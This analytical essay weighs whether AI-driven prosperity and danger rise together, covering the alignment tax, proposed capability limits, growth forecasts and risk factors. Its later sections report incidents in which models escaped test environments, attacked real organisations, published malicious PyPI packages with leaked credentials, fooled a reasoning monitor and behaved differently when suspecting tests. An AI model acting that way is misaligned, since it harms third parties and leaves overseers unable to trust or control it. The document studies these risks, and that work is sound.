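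Regulation could forbid the conversion even if it was profitable. Rules would be easier to enforce against the few companies that run the largest models than against everyone who has downloaded a model. The remaining reply is that narrow uses account for much of AI's value. Most people who use a spreadsheet do not want it to pursue goals between sessions, and a hospital that wants better diagnoses can buy exactly that. This reply is persuasive for such customers, but less so for someone who wants as much money or power as possible, because no set of bounded services would look for opportunities on its own as an agent does.

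The dispute is therefore about how much people lose by limiting agency, and how many of them would accept the loss.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call the performance that developers give up to make a system safe the alignment tax. If the most useful design has a value of V and the best safe design has a value of V*, the tax is

t = 1 − V*/V.

At a tax of zero, the safe design is as useful as any other, so developers have no reason to build a riskier one, while at 100 percent the safe design is worthless. The tax measures how well people can separate benefit from danger. It includes the losses from any method of doing so, such as using a tool instead of an agent, paying for monitors or releasing a product later.

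Competition determines how high a tax developers are willing to pay. Suppose that the unsafe design adds a probability p of a disaster, in which the developer would lose D. A developer interested only in money would choose the safe design if

t × V < p × D.

For example, suppose an unsafe design is worth 100 and adds a 5 percent chance of a disaster that would ruin the company, which would then lose 100. The company's expected loss is 5, so it would accept a tax of up to 5 percent. If the disaster cost the rest of society 10,000, society's expected loss would be 500, five times the value of the product. At any tax between 5 and 100 percent, the company would choose the unsafe design even though society should reject it. Liability for the damage would help only a little, because the company cannot pay more than it has.

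This condition explains how prosperity and danger could be strongly correlated even if separating them is technically possible. Safe designs might exist at every level of capability, but a high tax would lead competitors to use unsafe ones, and the most capable futures would again be the most dangerous. A rule that applied to everyone would reduce this pressure, because no company would lose customers to a less careful rival by using a safe design. The correlation across futures depends on the tax at the highest levels of capability, and the tax from monitoring may be low for present models but high for systems whose work people can't follow.

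Sytsma's simulations for RAND give a rough estimate of the tax from giving up agents. Over 20 years, the median growth gap of 2.6 percentage points a year would leave the tool economy about 40 percent smaller than the agent economy, and the average gap of 3.8 points would leave it a little over 50 percent smaller. These numbers probably overstate the tax because of the model's assumption about population growth, although they also leave out the cost of making agents safe.

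Even half of this loss would be far more than the company in the example would accept voluntarily. But the tax from other safety measures could be much lower. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Repairing a flawed environment might make a model both safer and better at its work, in which case the tax would be negative. Delays are harder to avoid. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment.

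### A ban defined by capability

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, says the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had established safety rules, and would direct the United States to seek international agreements. The bill has not become law.

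The benefits that would survive a ban on superintelligence depend on how the ban defines it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The definition also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban extends to systems with listed "precursor" traits, and Common Dreams reports that it would cover programs that can subvert shutdown commands.

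The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalize today's AI, and the wording gives critics a good case. Current models already match skilled people in many kinds of cognitive work, and the definition does not require them to exceed people in all of it. The phrase about subverting shutdown could also cover any capable coding agent that can edit files and stop processes on a computer, because such an agent has the skills to disable a simple off switch, even if it has no tendency to do so. A test of capability alone would treat that agent the same as a system that often resists shutdown.

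Defenders could reply that the breadth is necessary because a ban on finished agents alone would be easy to evade. A company could build a general model, sell it as a tool and leave customers to add the short program that turns it into an agent. The clause about easy modification prevents this by banning the general model, but it would probably also ban a Scientist AI as knowledgeable as its designers hope, even though that AI would have no goals.

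The bill therefore rests on the assumption that limiting generality can separate benefit from danger. It would still allow AlphaFold and most of the narrow uses that defenders of tools consider valuable. If most of AI's benefits lie in such uses, the country would give up little. But if they depend on broad automation, the ban would reduce prosperity along with danger, making futures high in both less likely without weakening the link between them.

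### A limit measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman don't want to rely on alignment alone because, even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

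Altman and Brockman expect capability itself to become dangerous when it exceeds people's ability to monitor it, so they reject the idea that danger lies only in bad goals. On this view, holding capability back until oversight catches up can separate benefit from danger over time.

The limit needs a yardstick, and Pachocki had proposed one eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p(i) is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position i, then for N tokens

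loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i), and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Since Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, he expects perplexity to track what developers and regulators care about. It would also reflect improvements in method, which a limit on computing power alone would miss.

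Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his own company's figures and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. 凤凰网 reports the comparisons Kaplan used to show how much this leaves out. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

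In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own figures similarly. The figures put GPT-5.2 at about the same level of pretraining as GPT-4, a model nearly three years older, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, with a huge leap up to GPT-6.2, and Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. Pachocki also wanted to combine it with other measurements.

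Kaplan also objects that companies could game the limit by adjusting how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without the model being weaker. 凤凰网 reports that he thinks this would cost them almost nothing. Even if nobody cheats, equally good models can get different scores. Mowshowitz mentions, for example, tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln p(i) is 400 for both. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 1.6 and its perplexity about 5. If the other uses 200 longer tokens, its loss is 2 and its perplexity about 7.4. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this problem, but not differences in training data or deliberate manipulation.

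Kaplan's remaining objection, the one most relevant to separability, is that companies barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Drexler and Bengio's group would want the opposite, because a pure predictor is the part of a modern system that most resembles a tool, and reinforcement learning turns it into an effective agent. A limit only on perplexity would restrict the predictor but leave companies free to make it more agentic.

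Kaplan also proposes measuring the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring evasion separately is useful only if equally capable models can differ in it. Kaplan's proposal therefore allows for some separation between benefit and danger, whereas a limit based on perplexity alone treats all models with the same score as equally risky.

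If developers kept to either kind of limit, futures with more capable AI would also have better oversight, which would weaken the correlation between prosperity and danger. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. But as Constantin points out, OpenAI's post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

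## How danger could rise without rapid economic growth

The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic discuss would weaken the correlation between prosperity and danger by making capable AI safer. The correlation could also weaken if capable AI is dangerous but adds little to economic output.

The figures for 2026 make this easy to imagine. By METR's estimate, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, yet the American economy grew at an ordinary pace. 虎嗅网's *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026) puts real growth in the second quarter at an annual rate of 1.5 percent, below the 2.1 percent markets had expected. The investor Cathie Wood responded that AI models were processing 25 times as many tokens as a year earlier, and that this would probably push growth into double digits. Messer's *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (2026) predicts that no boom will show up in the productivity data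 until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building with it.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February that a productivity take-off was already visible. The government had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output in the fourth quarter seemed to be growing by 3.7 percent (Fortune, 2026). He reasoned that productivity must have surged if so few extra workers produced so much more. He may be right, but his argument depends on a revision of more than two-thirds, which also shows how uncertain such data are.

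### How weak links limit output

Jones attributes the gap between capability and growth to weak links. His standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals became brittle in the cold. Better engines or computers could not have made up for the seals. Many products have similar weak links. A phone needs a design, working chips, shipping and marketing, and failure in any of these destroys much of its value.

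Companies automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. As the machines improve, more of the task gets done and its price falls. But people still need the other tasks in roughly the old proportions, so their spending shifts toward whatever machines cannot yet do, and further improvement at the automated tasks adds less and less to growth. Computers are the clearest case. Jones notes that a pocket now holds 100 million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s, but information technology has stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5 percent of US output since the 1980s.

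Suppose that an economy has ten tasks and 100 workers, ten on each task, and that every unit of output requires one unit of each task. AI then makes nine of the tasks ten times as fast. If the workers stay where they are, output does not change, because the tenth task still yields only as much as before. If they can move freely, about 53 of them will end up doing the tenth task and output will rise 5.3-fold. Even if AI made the nine tasks infinitely fast, output could not rise more than tenfold. So speeding up 90 percent of tasks changes output little only if something keeps workers from moving to the slow tasks. Workers often can't move quickly in practice, since a programmer, for example, cannot become an electrician in a month.

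Real tasks are usually less rigid than this. Economists measure how easily more of one task can replace less of another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero in the example. If σ is below one, and AI supplies without limit the tasks that make up a share s of GDP, while the inputs to all other tasks stay the same, output is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, an infinite supply of one input multiplies GDP by 1/(1 − s), where s is that input's share of GDP. Jones uses this version of the formula in his article for the Journal of Economic Perspectives (Summer 2026). Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinite software would make the country about 2 percent richer.

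For larger shares, the result depends heavily on σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites Jones's calculation that replacing all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. That figure assumes σ = 0.2; at σ = 0.5, the same automation would double GDP. Korinek and colleagues report that published estimates of σ fall both below and above one. If σ is above one, there would be no weak links, because plenty of one task could make up for a lack of another.

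Jones has since joined Anthropic. According to a note in the Chinese translation of his article, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), the company approached him when the article was already in proofs, and he would be on leave from Stanford and on Anthropic's payroll from June 30. He therefore made his argument before taking the job, but his work on the company's economic scenarios, published in September, came afterward.

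### Forecasts that accept the capability and doubt the growth

Weak links delay fast growth, but they do not rule it out. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of their later productivity growth would not have happened. In their view, growth comes mostly from moving new tasks to machines. Automation also produces ideas that lead to more automation, so the process speeds up. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

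These results are preliminary, and they rely on Jones and Tonetti asking ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated in which year, a measurement they themselves call heroic. The dates also depend on how soon automation happens. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

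The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are a useful test case because they agree with the AI companies that an explosion in capabilities is already happening and will continue. Yet they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They ask readers to think about how rich a country would become, since growth rates sound more modest than they are. The table does this for their baseline and two of the predictions they dispute.

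| Annual growth | Source of the figure | Size of the economy after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | US income per person, average of the past 150 years | 1.3 |
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas's baseline | 1.8–2.1 |
| 10–15% | Dario Amodei, as a possible effect of AI | 4.2–8.1 |
| 30% | Leopold Aschenbrenner, as possible in the coming decade | 51 |

Moll and Imas also dispute a post by the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They read this as growth of 100 percent a year.

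They concede that a textbook model can produce explosive growth, because machines that replace labor remove the labor bottleneck. But they object that five conditions would all have to hold. First, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy. Second, people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, when they might prefer human company or scarce land. Third, somebody would have to buy the extra output, and companies would have to invest in producing it. Fourth, AI would have to automate research well enough to make technology advance explosively. Fifth, AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the value that AI creates.

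The condition about cyber incidents matters most for the correlation because attacks that stop short of catastrophe would make a future with very capable AI both poorer and more dangerous. Weak links slow growth but don't determine how dangerous that future is.

Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than their claim, because a year of 12 percent growth would refute the claim without losing them the bet. They also stress that their uncertainty is enormous.

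### Scenarios without a catastrophe

In their scenarios, Korinek, Jones and their co-workers at Anthropic make separate assumptions about what AI can do and how much people use it. The table gives the values for 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
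| Share of all tasks in which people use AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The fourth column combines very capable AI with rapid adoption, but one could occur without the other. If AI could affect half of all tasks but people used it for only 20 percent of that work, it would reach 10 percent of tasks, slightly fewer than in the substantial scenario. The AI would be as capable as in the extreme scenario, but the boom would be far smaller. In the starting values for mid-2026, AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and people used it for 10 percent of that work, so it reached only about 1.4 percent of all tasks. This is a cautious estimate, based partly on how people use Anthropic's own models, but it may explain why the effect on GDP has been hard to see.

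The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so none of the three scenarios includes a catastrophe. Gizmodo's *Anthropic builds model to predict economy in 2030* mocked the omission because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade.

The omission does not make the figures wrong, but it means the 15.4 percent describes potential prosperity, not the growth people should expect if AI becomes that capable. The gap between potential and expected growth is probably widest in the extreme scenario. Anthropic's public guide to the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, says this scenario would likely require AI that recursively improves itself. That process would also leave the least time for safety work. Readers who compare the columns therefore see the benefits of three levels of AI without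 the risk that may rise fastest.

The growth figures are also open to doubt. Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understated effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In all three scenarios, faster research adds less than 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back and the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

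### Institutions and the pace of change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a new, superintelligent species. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still transform society, as electricity and the internet did, though only over decades.

The position has developed since then. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organizational change will set the pace of society's transformation. Their main example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through years of clinical trials. They also ask whether testing could become faster, and they criticize people who defend existing institutions for their own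 sake.

They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although they doubt it is close. They see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a discontinuity. He adds that no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

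This is plausible for jobs, because employers have to reorganize before they can replace people. But it does not rule out a laboratory milestone that suddenly makes AI more dangerous, and Kapoor and colleagues do not claim to rule one out. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks and want it to become central, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

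### Harm that needs no wide adoption

Anton Korinek, who leads the work on transformative AI in Anthropic's economics team, points out that AI can do amazing things and still have no economic impact if nobody uses it (quoted in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026). Slow adoption weakens the correlation between prosperity and danger only if AI can cause harm without being widely used.

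Slow adoption of AI weakens the correlation only if it holds back the benefits more than the harms, as the earlier example with two futures shows. Potential consumption was 1.5 in the low-capability future and 10 in the high-capability one, the chances of catastrophe were 1 and 20 percent, and the correlation coefficient was 0.33. Suppose that in half of the high-capability cases people adopt AI so slowly that potential consumption, over the period in question, also reaches only 1.5. If the danger in those cases is still 20 percent, the coefficient falls to about 0.20. If slow adoption also cuts the danger to 1 percent, the coefficient instead rises slightly, to about 0.36.

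Slow adoption would hold back some harms. A system cannot misuse authority over power grids, banks or weapons if nobody has given it that authority, and employers who are slow to automate are also slow to let AI make decisions. Mass unemployment requires wide adoption, and so does a gradual loss of human control as one organization after another hands over its decisions.

Other harms could come from a single user or system that damaged one of the economy's weak links. Jones gives the example of a bad actor who uses AI with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If ten equally important tasks have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and workers cannot move between them, an unlimited supply of one task raises output by 11 percent, but cutting one task to a tenth of its normal level lowers output by 47 percent.

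Institutions also slow the benefits of AI more than the dangers, because their rules mainly constrain people who follow them. A new drug has to pass trials before doctors can prescribe it, but someone who wanted to start a pandemic would release a pathogen without seeking approval.

A system could also cause harm before its developer releases it. The agent that led OpenAI to pause its work in September 2026 escaped from a test environment. Automating AI research also requires only a few companies to adopt AI, and their staff are among its most eager users.

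However, weak links also hinder attackers. An attack that takes ten steps fails if any one of them fails, and AI that can design a pathogen still needs somebody to grow and release it. A misaligned system trying to replace humanity would have to keep power stations and chip factories running, and without capable robots it would need people for that. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay the worst outcomes as well as the largest benefits. This protection is weakest against attacks carried out entirely in software. It is also weaker against a system that seeks control over people than against one that seeks to replace them, because the first can pay, deceive or threaten people to get the physical work done. Weak links offer little protection against a person or system that aims only to destroy, since destruction does not require a working economy afterwards.

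On balance, slow diffusion probably lowers the danger, but by less than it lowers growth. If so, the correlation is weaker over the next decade than Jones's original claim suggests. It could strengthen again over several decades if, as he expects, growth accelerates once machines have taken over nearly all the weak links. Only links that machines can never replace would permanently limit potential prosperity.

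### GDP as an indicator of danger

If fast growth and danger had the same cause and arrived together, governments could treat economic statistics as an alarm. The modified example shows how badly this could work. Before any growth figures come in, the chance of catastrophe is 8.6 percent. Suppose that growth then stays ordinary, no catastrophe has happened yet, and slow adoption does nothing to reduce the danger. The remaining possibilities are low capability, with a probability of 0.6, and high capability with slow adoption, with a probability of 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is now

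(0.6 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20) / 0.8 = 0.0575,

or just under 6 percent. If adoption always followed capability quickly, ordinary growth would have ruled out highly capable AI and reduced the estimate to 1 percent. Rapid growth, by contrast, would still be informative, since in this example it occurs only with highly capable AI and would raise the estimate to 20 percent. A boom is therefore a reason to worry, but the lack of one is only a weak reason to relax.

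GDP is also an imperfect measure of prosperity. It records the market value of what an economy produces, so it can miss much of the benefit when AI makes something better or nearly free. Moll and Imas expect it to understate welfare gains for reasons like this. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more than faster growth, for instance if AI-based research gave people now alive several more decades of healthy life. Such a future could be far more prosperous than the present even if GDP grew at an ordinary rate. Danger that seems to rise without prosperity may therefore sometimes be rising alongside prosperity that GDP misses.

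Direct tests of what models can do would give earlier warning than economic growth figures. A model's skill at breaking into computer systems, or its contribution to AI research, can change within months and does not depend on how quickly hospitals or insurers reorganize. But these tests measure capability, so they indicate misalignment danger only to the extent that more capable models are more likely to misuse their abilities, or do more damage when they do.

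## Whether more capable models behave more dangerously

In several results from 2026, newer and stronger models broke rules less often than the models they replaced. Capability tests would be a good guide to misalignment danger if the reverse were generally true. The newer models may still be more dangerous, because the expected harm depends on more than how often a model misbehaves.

### Four factors in expected harm

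Over a given period, the expected harm from a model's misbehavior is roughly

expected harm = N × p × u × D.

N is the number of opportunities the model has to do something harmful, and the propensity p is the share of those opportunities on which it tries. u is the chance that nobody catches the attempt in time, and D is the average damage when an attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) uses a coarser version, in which a model must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed. The company judges whether a model would make an attempt mainly from the model's behavior, and whether the attempt would succeed from its own monitoring and security.

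Capability raises D, because a model that programs better can break into more systems. It also tends to raise N, since customers give better models more work and more freedom. It could raise or lower u, because a more capable model is better at hiding what it does, but developers can also use it as a monitor. Propensity depends heavily on training. A model that understands its instructions breaks fewer rules by mistake, but training that rewards success on hard tasks may teach it to get around obstacles it should respect.

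A model with more opportunities and more power to act is usually also worth more to its customers. The link between value and danger therefore comes mainly from N and D, and it holds unless p and u fall fast enough to offset increases in N and D.

The formula uses averages, which can hide whether misbehavior is concentrated in high-stakes tasks. Suppose a model performs 1,000 tasks. A bad act would do 1 unit of damage in 990 of them and 1,000 units in the other ten. The model misbehaves in 1 percent of tasks and nobody catches it. If its bad acts fall on tasks at random, the expected damage is about 110 units. If they all fall on the ten high-stakes tasks, the damage is 10,000. Anthropic's update also considers this possibility. It predicts that the situations that trigger misbehavior will only rarely be good opportunities to do harm, but it does not rule out that they could coincide more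 often.

### The best-aligned model so far, and the riskiest

The update, published in April 2026, covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected customers. Anthropic wrote that the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released, yet rated its overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that the model took destructive actions at a rate of 0.8 percent, compared with 25 percent two generations earlier.

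Anthropic's reasons for the higher rating mostly concern the other factors. The model was much better at software engineering and cybersecurity, and therefore at working around restrictions. Staff also used it more autonomously than any earlier model. According to Anthropic, serious harm would be very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and people reviewed everything they did, but more likely if models did the work of senior engineers with little oversight. Mythos Preview was closer to the second case than its predecessors were. Anthropic's monitoring had also improved, but evidently not enough to offset these changes.

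Greater capability also weakened the evidence of good behavior. A previous model's record is a reason to trust a new model that resembles it. Mythos Preview was a larger step up from Claude Opus 4.6 than earlier releases had been from their predecessors, so Anthropic gave Opus 4.6's record less weight. The company also argued that its models up to Opus 4.6 could not have hidden bad goals reliably across heavy use, which made the lack of warning signs reassuring. The same lack of warning signs would offer little reassurance about a model that could hide its goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still describes strong covert capabilities as unlikely, but lists among its limitations that they may be stronger than the company believes and that propensities might change suddenly with scale.

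The ratings are qualitative, and Anthropic does not quantify the factors behind them, so outsiders can't check how much each one contributed. Still, a company has little commercial reason to call its newest model riskier than the last.

### Models that broke into real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered other organizations' systems without permission. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve secret data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

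An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after finding that it could not abort its task. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model entered unrelated accounts, then stopped after identifying them as real.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which set out to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public repository people use to install most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. To buy a phone number, it tried to use credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked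 credentials that the model used to get into a security vendor's database.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm, and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether this explained its actions, researchers edited the evidence and restarted the model from points in the transcript. When there were clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behavior did not meaningfully change unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

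An equally reckless model with less skill would probably have given up at the phone number. Customers want the same skill and persistence. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic all year to find flaws in its Firefox browser, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

But skill did not determine how reckless a model was. In a simulated replication of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 equals or exceeds Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model. Anthropic suspects that better training environments explain the lower rate, and found that more alignment training reduces biased reasoning on a separate test. If that explanation is right, the alignment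 tax on this improvement was small. The company nevertheless raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low when it released Mythos 5.1, because the incidents had made it less certain of its earlier judgment.

The incidents fit Barak's description of bounded misalignment. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between copies of a model and no attempt to evade oversight. But one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen would have caught the attack. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined how well current oversight would work as capabilities advance, and how it could degrade.

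### A 13-fold fall in bad behavior

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, Pogorelec reports, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. It was also more capable. It rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent. A Mozilla engineer said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on Firefox.

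Propensity in this test therefore fell by a factor of about 13 (39 / 3.1) while capability rose. If the chance of escaping detection stays the same, a 13-fold increase in N × D would offset this drop and leave expected harm unchanged. For instance, opportunities could quadruple while the damage from each successful act slightly more than triples.

Growth on that scale is plausible. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises a lower price and outputs up to 30 percent faster than the previous version's, both of which encourage more use. Cathie Wood estimated that the whole industry processed 25 times as many tokens after a year. If opportunities grew at that pace, they would increase almost fourfold in the five months between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, so expected harm would still fall unless damage per act more than tripled. But in under ten months, greater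 use alone would cancel the whole 13-fold improvement. Tokens are a crude measure of opportunities, since most are used for work in which little could go wrong. Still, the calculation suggests that developers would need to make improvements of this size repeatedly just to keep expected harm constant.

The sandbox rate is not the rate in ordinary use, although the discussion so far has treated it that way. Even for Mythos 5 alone, results vary enormously with the situation. Anthropic reported when it launched the model in June that an automated assessment had found little misaligned behavior. UK AISI then ran cybersecurity tests with internet access deliberately switched on, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the outcome.

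| Test of Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated assessment before release | "Low" level of misaligned behavior, similar to Opus 4.8 |
| UK AISI cybersecurity tests | Unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| Weakened sandbox | Outside credentials or files used in 39% of scenarios |
| Replication of the PyPI incident | Severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs |

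The rate is probably far below the last three figures in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. Serious incidents were rare even in cybersecurity testing. Anthropic first searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a million such runs would still include more than 40 involved in serious incidents.

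Tests also find only the problems that someone thought to look for. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved by permitted means, so its pre-release tests gave no warning of the incidents. In other simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues saw frontier models covertly change code, mislabel transcripts to influence what happened next, and help users commit fraud.

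Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. In the worst case, the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 92 percent of the scenarios and broke the rules in 39 percent of the rest, its measured rate of rule-breaking would be 3.1 percent. It would then be just as prone to breaking the rules as Mythos 5, and suspicion would account for the whole improvement.

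But suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In the replication of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. A model that believes this may see no reason for restraint, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. So the bias could go in either direction, probably depending on whether the model thinks it is being judged or only that its actions have no consequences.

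### Safety scores that follow capability

Comparing a few models from one company reveals little about capability in general, because the company changes its training each time. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for a pattern across many developers. They scored each model's capability from its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, using the single dimension along which results varied most, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer behavior. The correlation is 1 if the two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

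| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
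| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured capability. They warn that companies could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

The negative correlations are more relevant to misalignment. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. More capable models scored better on ETHICS but worse on the other two. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction between knowledge and propensity only tentatively, and insist that researchers check each benchmark instead of guessing from its name. The WMDP result is close to true by definition, since a model with more knowledge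 of biology will also have more knowledge of dangerous biology. It belongs under damage in the four-factor formula, and mostly concerns damage by people who misuse the model.

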